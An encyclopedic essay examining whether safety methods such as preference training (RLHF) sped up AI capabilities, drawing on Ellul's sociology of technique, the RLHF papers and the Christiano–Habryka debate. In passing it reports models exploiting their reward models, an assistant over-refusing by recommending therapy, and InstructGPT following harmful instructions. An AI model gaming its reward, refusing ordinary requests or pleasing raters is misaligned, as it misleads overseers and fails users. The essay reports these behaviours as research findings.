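# Whether AI Safety Techniques Accelerate AI Capabilities

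## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

According to the claim that AI safety techniques accelerate AI capabilities, some methods that researchers devised to make AI systems safer also made them more capable, more useful and easier to sell, so safety work contributed to the growth that those researchers hoped to manage. The usual example is preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers learn a reward from people's comparisons of a model's outputs and fine-tune the model to earn more of it. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people want. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought language models to a mass public after its release in November 2022.

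Some critics conclude from this example only that one method had a side effect its developers did not want, while others conclude that technical remedies for a technology's dangers always end up expanding the technology. The stronger conclusion resembles a thesis from the 1950s by the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who was writing about remedies for problems such as traffic, rubbish and crop pests.

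### What Ellul meant by technique

Ellul (1912–1994) taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux. He published *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* in 1954, and it was translated into English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, points out that the English title is misleading because it suggests a book about technology and its place in society. Ellul's subject was wider. On page 19, he uses "technique" for any operation that people carry out by a set method to reach a particular end, which includes striking a flint for a spark, as Heystee (2023) explains in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*. On page xxv, he defines modern technique as the totality of methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reasoning and that are as efficient as the current stage of development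 allows.

Ellul's definition of technique covers machines, accounting, advertising, police procedure and the standardised school test. The New Atlantis uses the test to illustrate his way of thinking. Once schools adopt it, everyone's main concern becomes finding better ways to meet the standard, and people lose sight of the purposes of education. By the same definition, a safety test or a procedure for collecting human ratings of a chatbot's answers is technique just as much as the chips the chatbot runs on. Ellul has no separate category for protective methods, which is partly why his thesis is relevant to them.

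Ellul did not think tools had always behaved this way. Heystee reads pages 64 to 72 as saying that in earlier societies techniques were few, local and slow to spread, and that people fitted them to a way of life they valued for other reasons. Ellul thought this changed around the end of the eighteenth century, when long-accumulated technical experience combined with a growing population, a suitable economy, a society flexible enough to be reorganized and a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities. His thesis is about societies with these conditions.

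### Self-augmentation

Ellul returned to the growth of technique in *The Technological System* (English translation 1980), whose translator writes "technology" where the earlier book has "technique". He writes that self-augmentation means "everything occurs as if the technological system were growing by an internal, intrinsic force". The words "as if" matter because Ellul denies that technique is a being with intentions. He compares its growth to a market, which arises from many separate offers and purchases without anyone setting out to create it, yet follows regularities that no buyer or seller chose. In the same way, engineers, managers, officials and researchers each improve something in a narrow field for their own reasons, and nobody decides on the total. Ellul often writes that technique "does" or "requires" something. Heystee treats this as a manner of speaking and, where possible,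 rewrites such sentences so that people perform the operations.

Ellul gives two main reasons for expecting growth of this kind. One is that small improvements combine. He argues in *The Technological System* that no one invented television in a single act, because the parts already existed and someone had only to put them together. In his view, a hundred people who study a problem for a given time get further than one person who studies it a hundred times as long. Individual talent matters little, since an average student or a diligent worker who knows one sector well can contribute, and technicians are interchangeable. Countries with similar equipment and problems therefore arrive at the same inventions, often only months apart, so Ellul thought stealing technical secrets made little difference. *The Technological Society* states more bluntly, in a passage on pages 90 to 92 that Heystee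 quotes, that the preceding technical situation alone determines what comes next and that human intervention is only "an incidental cause".

The other reason, which matters more for AI safety, is that solutions create problems. "Technology nourishes itself with its own failures," Ellul writes in *The Technological System*. Farmers who have used pesticides cannot stop, because the insects have adapted and would be worse than before. High-yield rice and wheat need chemical fertiliser. Better packaging produces more rubbish, and cities build incinerators to burn it. His fullest example is the scrapped car. Manufacturers fill the roads with cars, so other firms build plants to crush them (one at Athis-Mons in France could take 75,000 tons a year), and then somebody has to set up an administration to coordinate their collection. Each technique leaves a problem that people cannot ignore and that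 only another technique can deal with. *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's sociology, adds that success has the same effect as failure. Improvements in car-making spread to materials science and logistics but also produced congestion and urban sprawl, and people answered both with further innovation.

Ellul also discusses a case close to safety research. American spending on research and development rose from 2.4 per cent of the federal budget in 1948 to 12.6 per cent in 1965. In a crisis around 1966, critics challenged its purposes as well as its returns, and researchers turned increasingly to problems such as pollution. Ellul sees this as a change of field rather than a society bringing its technology under control. He writes in *The Technological System* that after two or three years of doubt, nobody was challenging technical growth itself, and cleaning up had become part of it.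 In the same chapter he quotes the sociologist Michel Crozier, who held that an organisation's capacity to innovate grows with its ability to control the bad effects of innovation. Most of the critics' argument about AI safety techniques is Crozier's point applied to AI. A developer that can stop its model from insulting or misleading customers is in a position to sell a stronger one.

Ellul describes two further mechanisms that involve no new problem. The first is that organisations outlive their purpose. When a country has enough roads, it still has road-builders and machines, and they keep building. The second is that rivals copy one another, so once one team opens a line of research, dozens of others join it.

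### Automatism of technical choice

Self-augmentation is about where new techniques come from. Ellul's companion thesis, the automatism of technical choice, is that people adopt the most efficient method as if no choice were involved. Heystee, following page 80 of *The Technological Society*, compares this to arithmetic. Once engineers have measured the options against each other, there is no more room for a personal decision than in working out whether four is greater than three.

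Ellul is less strict in his later book, *The Technological System*. He allows that automatism leaves "a large measure of indetermination", because people can usually choose among several methods at the start, and they try them all. The results then eliminate the technically worse methods. His example is the nuclear reactor. The United States chose enriched uranium as fuel, while France and Britain chose natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for bombs. Ellul says that after years of expensive trials, France and Britain had to admit that only enriched uranium would do for generating electricity. Canada's heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, however, so the example is less clear-cut than he suggests.

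Competition enforces the weeding. An engineer who insists on century-old methods will not find work, and a country that declines an efficient technique will face others that have adopted it. This part of the thesis applies most directly to AI companies. If a method makes models better, a company that refuses it falls behind those that use it, even if the method's inventor had safety in mind.

The political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel objected that every technical development originates in a decision. In *The Technological System*, Ellul grants that such decisions happen, but replies that a technical upbringing has already shaped the people who make them and that existing techniques fix their options. Ellul and his critics disagree mainly about whether this reply succeeds. The later section on whether technical safety work must add to capability returns to this question.

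Heystee applies both theses to AI. On this reading, engineers developed image recognition and language processing mainly because earlier techniques had produced more data than anyone could handle, and only secondarily out of curiosity or for money. Heystee is applying the theory here more than reporting a finding about the field's history, and the passage concerns data processing, not safety. A second passage is closer to the subject of safety. Warnings about AI usually assume that people can develop it in better or worse ways, and Heystee answers with Ellul's example of the atomic bomb. Ellul held that the bomb was a necessary stage in research on nuclear power, so nobody could have taken the useful part and left the rest.

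### Terms from AI research

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is one part of AI safety, which also includes testing for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse and other protective work. Capability means how well a system performs tasks, whatever people use it for. A model can be capable but badly aligned, for example if it writes fluent, persuasive falsehoods when its user wants the truth. It can also be well aligned but not very capable, if it tries to do exactly what its user asks but cannot add up. Much of the dispute comes from ordinary uses in which alignment and capability are harder to separate. For example, if a new training method makes a model more likely to supply working code when a programmer asks for it, the model becomes better aligned with the programmer's request and also scores higher on a coding test.

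The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a system safer. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before safety training and 76 afterwards, the tax is four points. If it answers 83 afterwards, the tax is minus three points, and the developer has a commercial reason to do the training even if no one there cares about safety. Researchers call such a gain a capabilities externality when it is a side effect of safety research.

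The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If one laboratory publishes a method in 2022 that another would have found a year later, the publication's counterfactual effect is whatever followed from having the method a year earlier. This may be much less than everything people went on to do with it.

### Four claims that people run together

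The most modest claim is that some safety methods raised capability, and one clear case would be enough to support it. An experimenter could test a method by training two copies of a model on the same budget, one with the method and one without, and comparing them on tasks unrelated to safety. The experimenter would also need to check whether the method gave the model a new ability or only made an existing one easier to reach, for instance by prompting the copy trained without it as skilfully as possible. Sales figures would not be enough to show that capability rose, since a product can become more convenient without becoming more capable.

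A further claim is that these methods raised capability earlier than would otherwise have happened. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the safety researchers had done something else, so the evidence has to be historical. It includes whether other groups were already working on the same method, how good the available substitutes were, how long competitors took to catch up, and whether investment and release schedules changed after the method appeared. Ellul's view is hard to reconcile with this claim. If interchangeable technicians reach the same results within months of each other, then a safety researcher can bring a method forward by months at most by publishing it, or delay it by no more than that by withholding it. A critic who cites Ellul on the inevitability of technical growth and also blames particular researchers for a large part of that growth needs to explain how both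 can be true.

A third claim is that the harm exceeded the safety gained. The size of the speed-up doesn't settle this. Someone who accepts that preference training sped up AI by a year can still think it was worthwhile if the alternative was equally powerful models that followed people's requests less closely, and even a small speed-up could be regrettable if the method added little safety. Judging the claim requires estimates of the harm and the safety gained on a common scale. The harm includes the preparation time lost and the damage that stronger systems do in the meantime. The safety gained includes the accidents and misuse that the method prevented and whatever researchers learned from applying it. One would also need a view of what developers would have released without the method. Some of these inputs can be measured, but the weight a person gives to a small chance of catastrophe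 cannot, and it can decide the answer by itself.

The strongest claim is that any technical safety work must accelerate AI capabilities. Examples cannot establish this, because the claim also covers work that nobody has done yet. Its defenders need to explain what mechanism makes the effect unavoidable. Taken literally, the claim would be refuted by a single safety method that reduced some risk without making models more capable or development faster. Ellul's own version would survive such a counterexample. In *The Technological System*, he applies self-augmentation to technique as a whole and concedes that people can halt a particular technique for a time, but he expects growth that stops in one area to resume in another. Testing his version would require looking at the whole field to see whether AI development slows when safety researchers choose projects that add little to capability,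 or when a developer withholds a useful method, or whether the money and people move elsewhere.

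## How preference training made language models usable

How much preference training added depends on what language models could do without it. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue any text that a person types in. This is useful for finishing a half-written news story but less useful for getting an answer to a question, because many things besides an answer can follow a question on a web page.

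OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), often went wrong in this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more writing assignments in the same style. Asked what a certain list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. Both continuations are plausible, because a page with one writing exercise probably has others, and a question about code may well come from an exam. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the code question roughly half the time.

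Skilled users could get better results from GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, which puts some worked examples before the request so that the natural continuation is another answer of the same kind. Finding a good prompt took effort, and two of the InstructGPT researchers competed to find the best opening text, each spending an hour on it. So GPT-3 already had some of the abilities that people later credited to preference training, but ordinary users had trouble using them.

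### From comparisons to a reward

The simplest remedy is to have people write good answers, called demonstrations, to a set of requests and fine-tune the model to imitate them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes two weaknesses of imitation. The training objective rewards the model for matching the human text token by token, so it doesn't distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to copy bad demonstrations along with good ones.

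Preference training therefore adds a second kind of data. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, which they can do even when they could not have written either answer themselves. Choosing between answers is also easier to do consistently than scoring them out of ten, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

Developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered so that it outputs a single number for each answer. If rA and rB are the rewards of answers A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

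P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that the labeller chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. When A's reward is higher by 1, the error (the negative logarithm of the predicted chance of the labeller's choice) is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The larger error leads to a larger adjustment.

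The formula depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged. Because the scale has no natural zero, OpenAI's researchers chose one by shifting the rewards so that human-written answers averaged 0.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer to a request, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method is affordable because nobody has to read these answers. A reward model trained on a few tens of thousands of human judgements can score hundreds of thousands of new answers.

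Relying on a reward model also makes the method fragile, because the reward model only approximates people's judgments. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against the same reward model, each more heavily than the last. Light training produced results that people liked better, but with further training people liked the results less even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences, because the language model had learned to produce answers that the reward model scored too highly.

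To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

score = reward − β × log(new model's probability of the answer / starting model's probability)

The number β sets how strict the penalty is. For example, one answer might have a reward of 1.5 and a log-ratio of 2, which means the new model is about seven times as likely to write it as the starting model was. Another might have a higher reward, 1.6, but a log-ratio of 5, which means the new model is almost 150 times as likely to write it. With β at 0.1, the first answer scores 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and the second scores 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. With β at 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, the scores are 1.46 and 1.50, so the second answer scores higher.

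Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from settling on a single style of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most reliable. Developers disagree about how strong the penalty needs to be. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, set β at 0.001 and thought they might not have needed the penalty at all.

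### Backflips and Reddit summaries

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train systems for tasks where nobody could write down a reward. Their example is a robot scrambling an egg, where success is hard to define as a function of the robot's sensor readings. They showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. Earlier researchers had also learned rewards from people's choices, but in much simpler settings. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks at a reasonable cost.

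With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, without access to the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, using 5,500 comparisons each. With human feedback, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a driving game, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars, but it failed to get past the first level of Qbert. The best-known result is a one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The experiments also produced an early case of a system exploiting its reward model. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, so rallies continued indefinitely.

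Christiano and colleagues gave a safety reason for this work. They cited concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, and they hoped to let powerful systems serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". They also wrote in the introduction that removing the need for a well-specified reward would greatly expand the possible impact of deep reinforcement learning. Wider usefulness was therefore a stated aim, so the term "capabilities externality", which implies a side effect, fits this case badly.

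Stiennon and colleagues, all at OpenAI, applied the method to language models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained the models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, and measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43%. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time after a correction for length. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, on which it had received no feedback.

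The comparison does not control for the amount of human data, which matters for any claim about capability. The feedback models drew on thousands of hours of labellers' work, and the researchers could not afford to spend the same amount on high-quality demonstrations for the comparison model. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more human data of any kind.

Long-term safety was again part of the stated motive. A wrong summary does little harm and is easy to spot, but Stiennon and colleagues expected more capable systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They wrote that the method could work for any task where people can compare outputs, including dialogue, translation and music, and warned that someone could use it to make a model more manipulative.

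### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from a single task to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they recognised harmful or sensitive text, labelled the data. They wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to another 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Customers trying earlier versions of the model had written about four-fifths of the prompts used for ranking, so the alignment data reflected what paying users wanted from the beginning.

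Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a good few-shot prompt. If people's choices follow the formula above, these percentages correspond to reward gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9, so a good prompt closed about half the gap without any training. That half of the gain came from easier access to abilities GPT-3 already had. The other half could be new ability or existing ability that the prompt failed to reach, and a preference test cannot distinguish between them.

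In the most quoted result, labellers preferred the answers of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a model with 175 billion. Later accounts differ on which 175-billion-parameter model that was. Ouyang and colleagues claim that the smaller model beat GPT-3, both with and without a few-shot prompt, but they do not claim that it beat the 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The confusion is understandable, because their main chart rates every model by how often labellers preferred its answers to that model's.

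Demonstrations account for part of the improvement. Raters scored the preference-trained models highest, followed by the model trained on demonstrations, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3. InstructGPT beat the demonstration model about 73% of the time. That figure is the closest available measure of what the comparisons and reinforcement learning added, but it is imperfect because the demonstration model used less computing power and less human data.

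Preference training took much less computation than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for a day. Fine-tuning on demonstrations took 4.9, and the full preference training took 60, less than 2% of the pretraining total. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

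Answers became more accurate as well. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also wrote about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but it showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

Preference training also made the model worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, a loss known as an alignment tax. In experiments on the smallest model, raising β to a hundred times its usual value did not restore the lost scores, and it reduced the reward considerably. A better fix was to mix some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that each update also trained the model to predict ordinary text. Labellers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without the added text. The table gives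 scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Preference training alone | With pretraining text mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

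Mixing in pretraining text recovered less of the lost performance when the prompt had no worked examples. On the reading benchmark DROP, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. So by 2022 the same training had made a model that people strongly preferred but that was worse at some kinds of reading. Whether its capability rose depends on which tasks one counts. Ouyang and colleagues point out that question answering and classification made up only about 18% of what their customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

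They said they wanted to find general ways to align AI systems, including future systems more capable than people, and they described preference training as a building block in several proposals for doing so. They also wanted alignment to reduce performance as little as possible, because people would have a reason to use unaligned models if aligned ones performed worse. On this view, a safety method has to preserve usefulness to be adopted, and a developer who succeeds in that has also made a better product.

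### Larger models gained where smaller ones lost

Anthropic's first papers on assistants examined whether the tax was unavoidable. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, began with a method that needs no training, putting 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. This improved the model's behaviour. Small models did worse on language and programming tests with the long prompt, probably because it interfered with the task, but large models did about equally well with or without it.

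Askell and colleagues say they aimed to align general-purpose AI systems with human preferences and values. They thought highly capable systems might pose quite different problems from current ones, and wanted an aligned system at the current level as a baseline for studying those problems. They add that if efforts like theirs kept failing, that would be a strong argument for more caution about building larger models. They also found that learning from ranked answers worked much better than imitation for tasks with degrees of quality, such as summarising, but made little difference for tasks with only right or wrong results, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

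The following year, Bai and colleagues applied full preference training to seven models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. The smaller models lost accuracy. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy when they answered without worked examples and scored about the same as before with them. The researchers mention in a footnote that anyone who studied only small models would have concluded that alignment reduces capability. Preference training also improved the programming scores of models that the researchers had first fine-tuned on code. They attribute this improvement to better instruction-following in general.

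If preference training had taught the larger models many new facts or ways of reasoning, they should have improved on prompts with worked examples too. They improved only on prompts without examples, so the training seems to have acted more like a few-shot prompt, which helps the model interpret the question. The coding result suggests something similar. Bai and colleagues ask whether preference training teaches new skills or only directs a model towards some of the things it could already do, and call the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined. They found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the distance between the new model and the starting model, as one would expect if the changes were small. They tentatively suggest that as long as this relation holds, training does much the same as sampling many answers from the original model and keeping the best.

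The tax seems to depend on the training recipe as well as the size of the model. InstructGPT was larger than any of Anthropic's models, but when trained without pretraining text in the mix, it lost accuracy on HellaSwag, a test on which Anthropic's large models improved. Its losses on SQuADv2 were bigger at 175 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI fine-tuned on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. A GPT-3 given only that kind of fine-tuning also scored lower on HellaSwag, so the demonstrations may have caused part of the loss.

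Based on their results, Bai and colleagues expected aligned models to be "more user-friendly and deployable than their raw counterparts", which left little reason to release the raw ones.

### One reward for helpful and safe

Preference training could serve both safety and usefulness partly because of how its developers defined alignment. Askell and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and Ouyang and colleagues adopt nearly the same definition. Making a model more helpful, even at writing advertisements, makes it better aligned under this definition.

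The other part of the explanation is technical. Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each answer to determine which answers to make more likely. If one answer is more useful and another more cautious, somebody must decide how to trade the two off, and the reward reflects that decision. OpenAI told the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but reversed these priorities for the final evaluation. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would have required difficult design decisions, which Ouyang and colleagues left for later. They write that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually did what the user asked, even if this could cause harm. It had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones, and when a prompt told it to be as offensive as possible, it wrote more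 toxic text than GPT-3 did.

Anthropic collected judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness separately. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers counted as the worse one. A reward model trained only on the first set did much worse than chance on the second, and vice versa. This makes sense because a clear answer to someone planning a bank robbery is both helpful and harmful. A reward model trained on both sets learned to score help higher in most conversations and refusal higher in some, and larger reward models did this better.

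The combined reward could still go wrong. Some of Anthropic's earlier models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a refusal is easy to learn and gets a high score for harmlessness, whereas being helpful takes skill. Their data made this worse because crowdworkers had only picked out the more harmful reply, so it didn't show what an excellent response to a dangerous request would look like. The researchers partly corrected the problem by using more prompts that called for a helpful answer.

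DeepMind took a different approach with Sparrow, a dialogue system described in September 2022. The aim was to make such systems more helpful, correct and harmless. DeepMind trained one model to predict which reply people would prefer and another to predict whether a reply broke any of a list of written rules, such as a ban on threats. Using separate models made it easier to see what each judgement contributed, but DeepMind still had to combine their scores to train Sparrow.

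Developers can separate helpfulness from harmlessness, even though a single reward can cover both. Anthropic also used the same algorithm to train models on helpfulness data alone. These models followed instructions well, but people could make them misbehave far more easily. *Constitutional AI* (2022) starts with such models and then trains them to be harmless using AI-generated feedback. A developer can therefore keep the commercially valuable part of preference training and leave out the refusals. A model trained only to be harmless would have no customers, because it can earn a high reward by declining to answer.

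### ChatGPT and later models

Between the summarising work and ChatGPT, OpenAI built WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering a question and learned from people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI said it aimed to make answers more truthful and easier to check. Bai and colleagues saw WebGPT as complementary to their own work, and Ouyang and colleagues suggested combining its methods with theirs.

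ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI described it as a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had used the same training method, with small changes in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI started from a newer model in its GPT-3.5 series, so ChatGPT got much of its knowledge and skill from further pretraining, and its ability to converse mainly from fine-tuning. Seven months earlier, Bai and colleagues had already described a chat interface in which people asked a model for help with any task involving text and chose between two replies. People dispute how ChatGPT affected investment and how much credit or blame safety researchers deserve for that effect.

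Preference training is now one stage among several. Developers also use reinforcement learning with rewards that need no human judgement, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a model trained to reason at length before answering, describes using both methods. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek relied on automatic checks. It avoided learned reward models there because the language model tends to exploit their errors in long training runs, as Stiennon and colleagues had seen with summaries. For general requests, where a program cannot judge the answers, DeepSeek used reward models trained on preferences, with one stage aimed at making the model more helpful and harmless.

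## Whether preference training sped up AI development

The argument that preference training sped up AI development is that it made ChatGPT easy enough for the public to use, ChatGPT's popularity persuaded investors and technology companies to spend more on AI, and the extra money and competition led to stronger systems sooner. Each step needs its own evidence. Preference training may have contributed little to ChatGPT's popularity, and the increased spending may only have been investment that would otherwise have come later.

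### From a popular chatbot to a spending race

The best evidence is on user numbers. The bank UBS estimated from web-traffic data that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. About 13 million people visited it on an average day that month, more than twice as many as in December. In twenty years of following the industry, UBS's analysts could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster.

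The effect on revenue in those first months is harder to trace. ChatGPT was free at launch, and other companies were already making money from language models. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, noted in early 2023 that applications built on such models were earning hundreds of millions of dollars and that start-ups were raising money at billion-dollar valuations. ChatGPT probably affected investment more through the expectations it created than through its revenue.

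Rivals responded quickly to ChatGPT. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, released a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February 2023, and many people credited ChatGPT with starting a race between Microsoft and Google. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a history by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, describes the launch as one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. Ngo quotes figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, and that the capital expenditure of five technology companies now exceeds global investment in producing oil and natural gas. These totals reflect everything that has happened in AI since 2022, including much stronger models, so ChatGPT accounts for an unknown share of them and preference training for only part of that share.

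### Christiano's defence of his work

By early 2023, two years after Christiano left OpenAI, critics were saying that work like his had sped up the development of the AI systems it was supposed to make safe, and he published a defence of it.

He had never regarded preference training as a complete solution. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, judge a system's actions, and to train the system towards the actions they liked. He expected problems once systems did things that people could not evaluate, and he wanted to study remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in its deeper faults, and someone first had to get the basic method working.

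Christiano then argued that preference training had sped up AI progress only slightly. It made little difference to companies' profits at the time, he said, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious faults. It would matter more as models improved, but by then more people would have a reason to develop it. Safety researchers were also a small fraction of the field and were not trying to speed it up. He pointed out that the transformer (the neural-network design behind modern language models) and the practice of pretraining it on large amounts of text both came from researchers whose work had nothing to do with alignment.

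He also disliked slowing AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and the public would resist new ones. That would be a poor way to reduce the harm taxes do, though someone who wanted lower taxes might approve.

In a note he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language-model training, put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He also made what he called wild guesses that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

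He admitted that he had expected the more advanced remedies to start working on fairly small language models and had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up work did not go well even on GPT-3. He thought the strongest argument against his work was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop preference training and meanwhile studied methods that worked on smaller models. If so, the head start improved safety less than he had planned. Ngo is harsher and writes that, to a first approximation, the promised next step never came.

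### Whether imitation would have been good enough

Oliver Habryka replied that he was very confused by Christiano's position. Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that runs websites and meeting places for people concerned about AI risk. ChatGPT had just succeeded, and he thought preference training was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of its success to preference training.

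OpenAI built ChatGPT on a newer and better pretrained model than GPT-3, so it is too strong to call preference training "almost the only difference" between them. Christiano noted that OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users, whereas GPT-3 was mainly a tool for developers, and had made ChatGPT much easier to access. He added that most people had not noticed how good language models already were, so they reacted to several years of progress at once. Another participant in the exchange thought the free chat window explained most of the excitement, and that a journalist or investor would have been just as impressed by a chatbot made with imitation and clever prompts. Someone who had tried to hold conversations with an earlier OpenAI model disagreed, because they had found ChatGPT noticeably better at dialogue on the day it came out. A third person suspected that this improvement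 came from ChatGPT's longer memory within a conversation, and doubted that preference training was responsible for the longer memory.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. It trained the earlier text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which the newer model did only modestly better. But according to OpenAI's documentation, the company fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Both models therefore learned from human judgements, and comparing them mostly shows what reinforcement learning adds once a developer has those judgements. The two may also have differed in their pretraining data.

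InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the model trained only on demonstrations is more direct evidence of how well imitation works. It corresponds to a reward gap of about 1, compared with 1.7 between InstructGPT and plain GPT-3, so demonstrations alone produced roughly two-fifths of the improvement. Saying that imitation works "nearly as well" therefore seems too generous, even allowing for the demonstration model's smaller budget.

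Ngo argues against Christiano by citing the smallest InstructGPT's win over a model with 175 billion parameters, which he believes was fine-tuned on demonstrations. The win was over GPT-3 without that fine-tuning, so it doesn't help compare preference training with fine-tuning on demonstrations. Ngo also notes an objection from the AI researcher Beth Barnes, who thinks InstructGPT's advantage is probably inflated because OpenAI had trained it to please its labellers. Ngo later accepted that correcting for this could greatly reduce the advantage.

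Average preferences may also be the wrong measure. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst things it will say, especially to people trying to provoke it. One participant suggested that preference training improves good answers only a little but does much more to prevent bad ones. Habryka thought that controversial statements had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, and that writing enough demonstrations to prevent them would have taken much more work than preference training. Christiano answered that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because the underlying models were much weaker. He added that demonstrations give developers finer control over a model's behaviour, even if the resulting model is worse overall.

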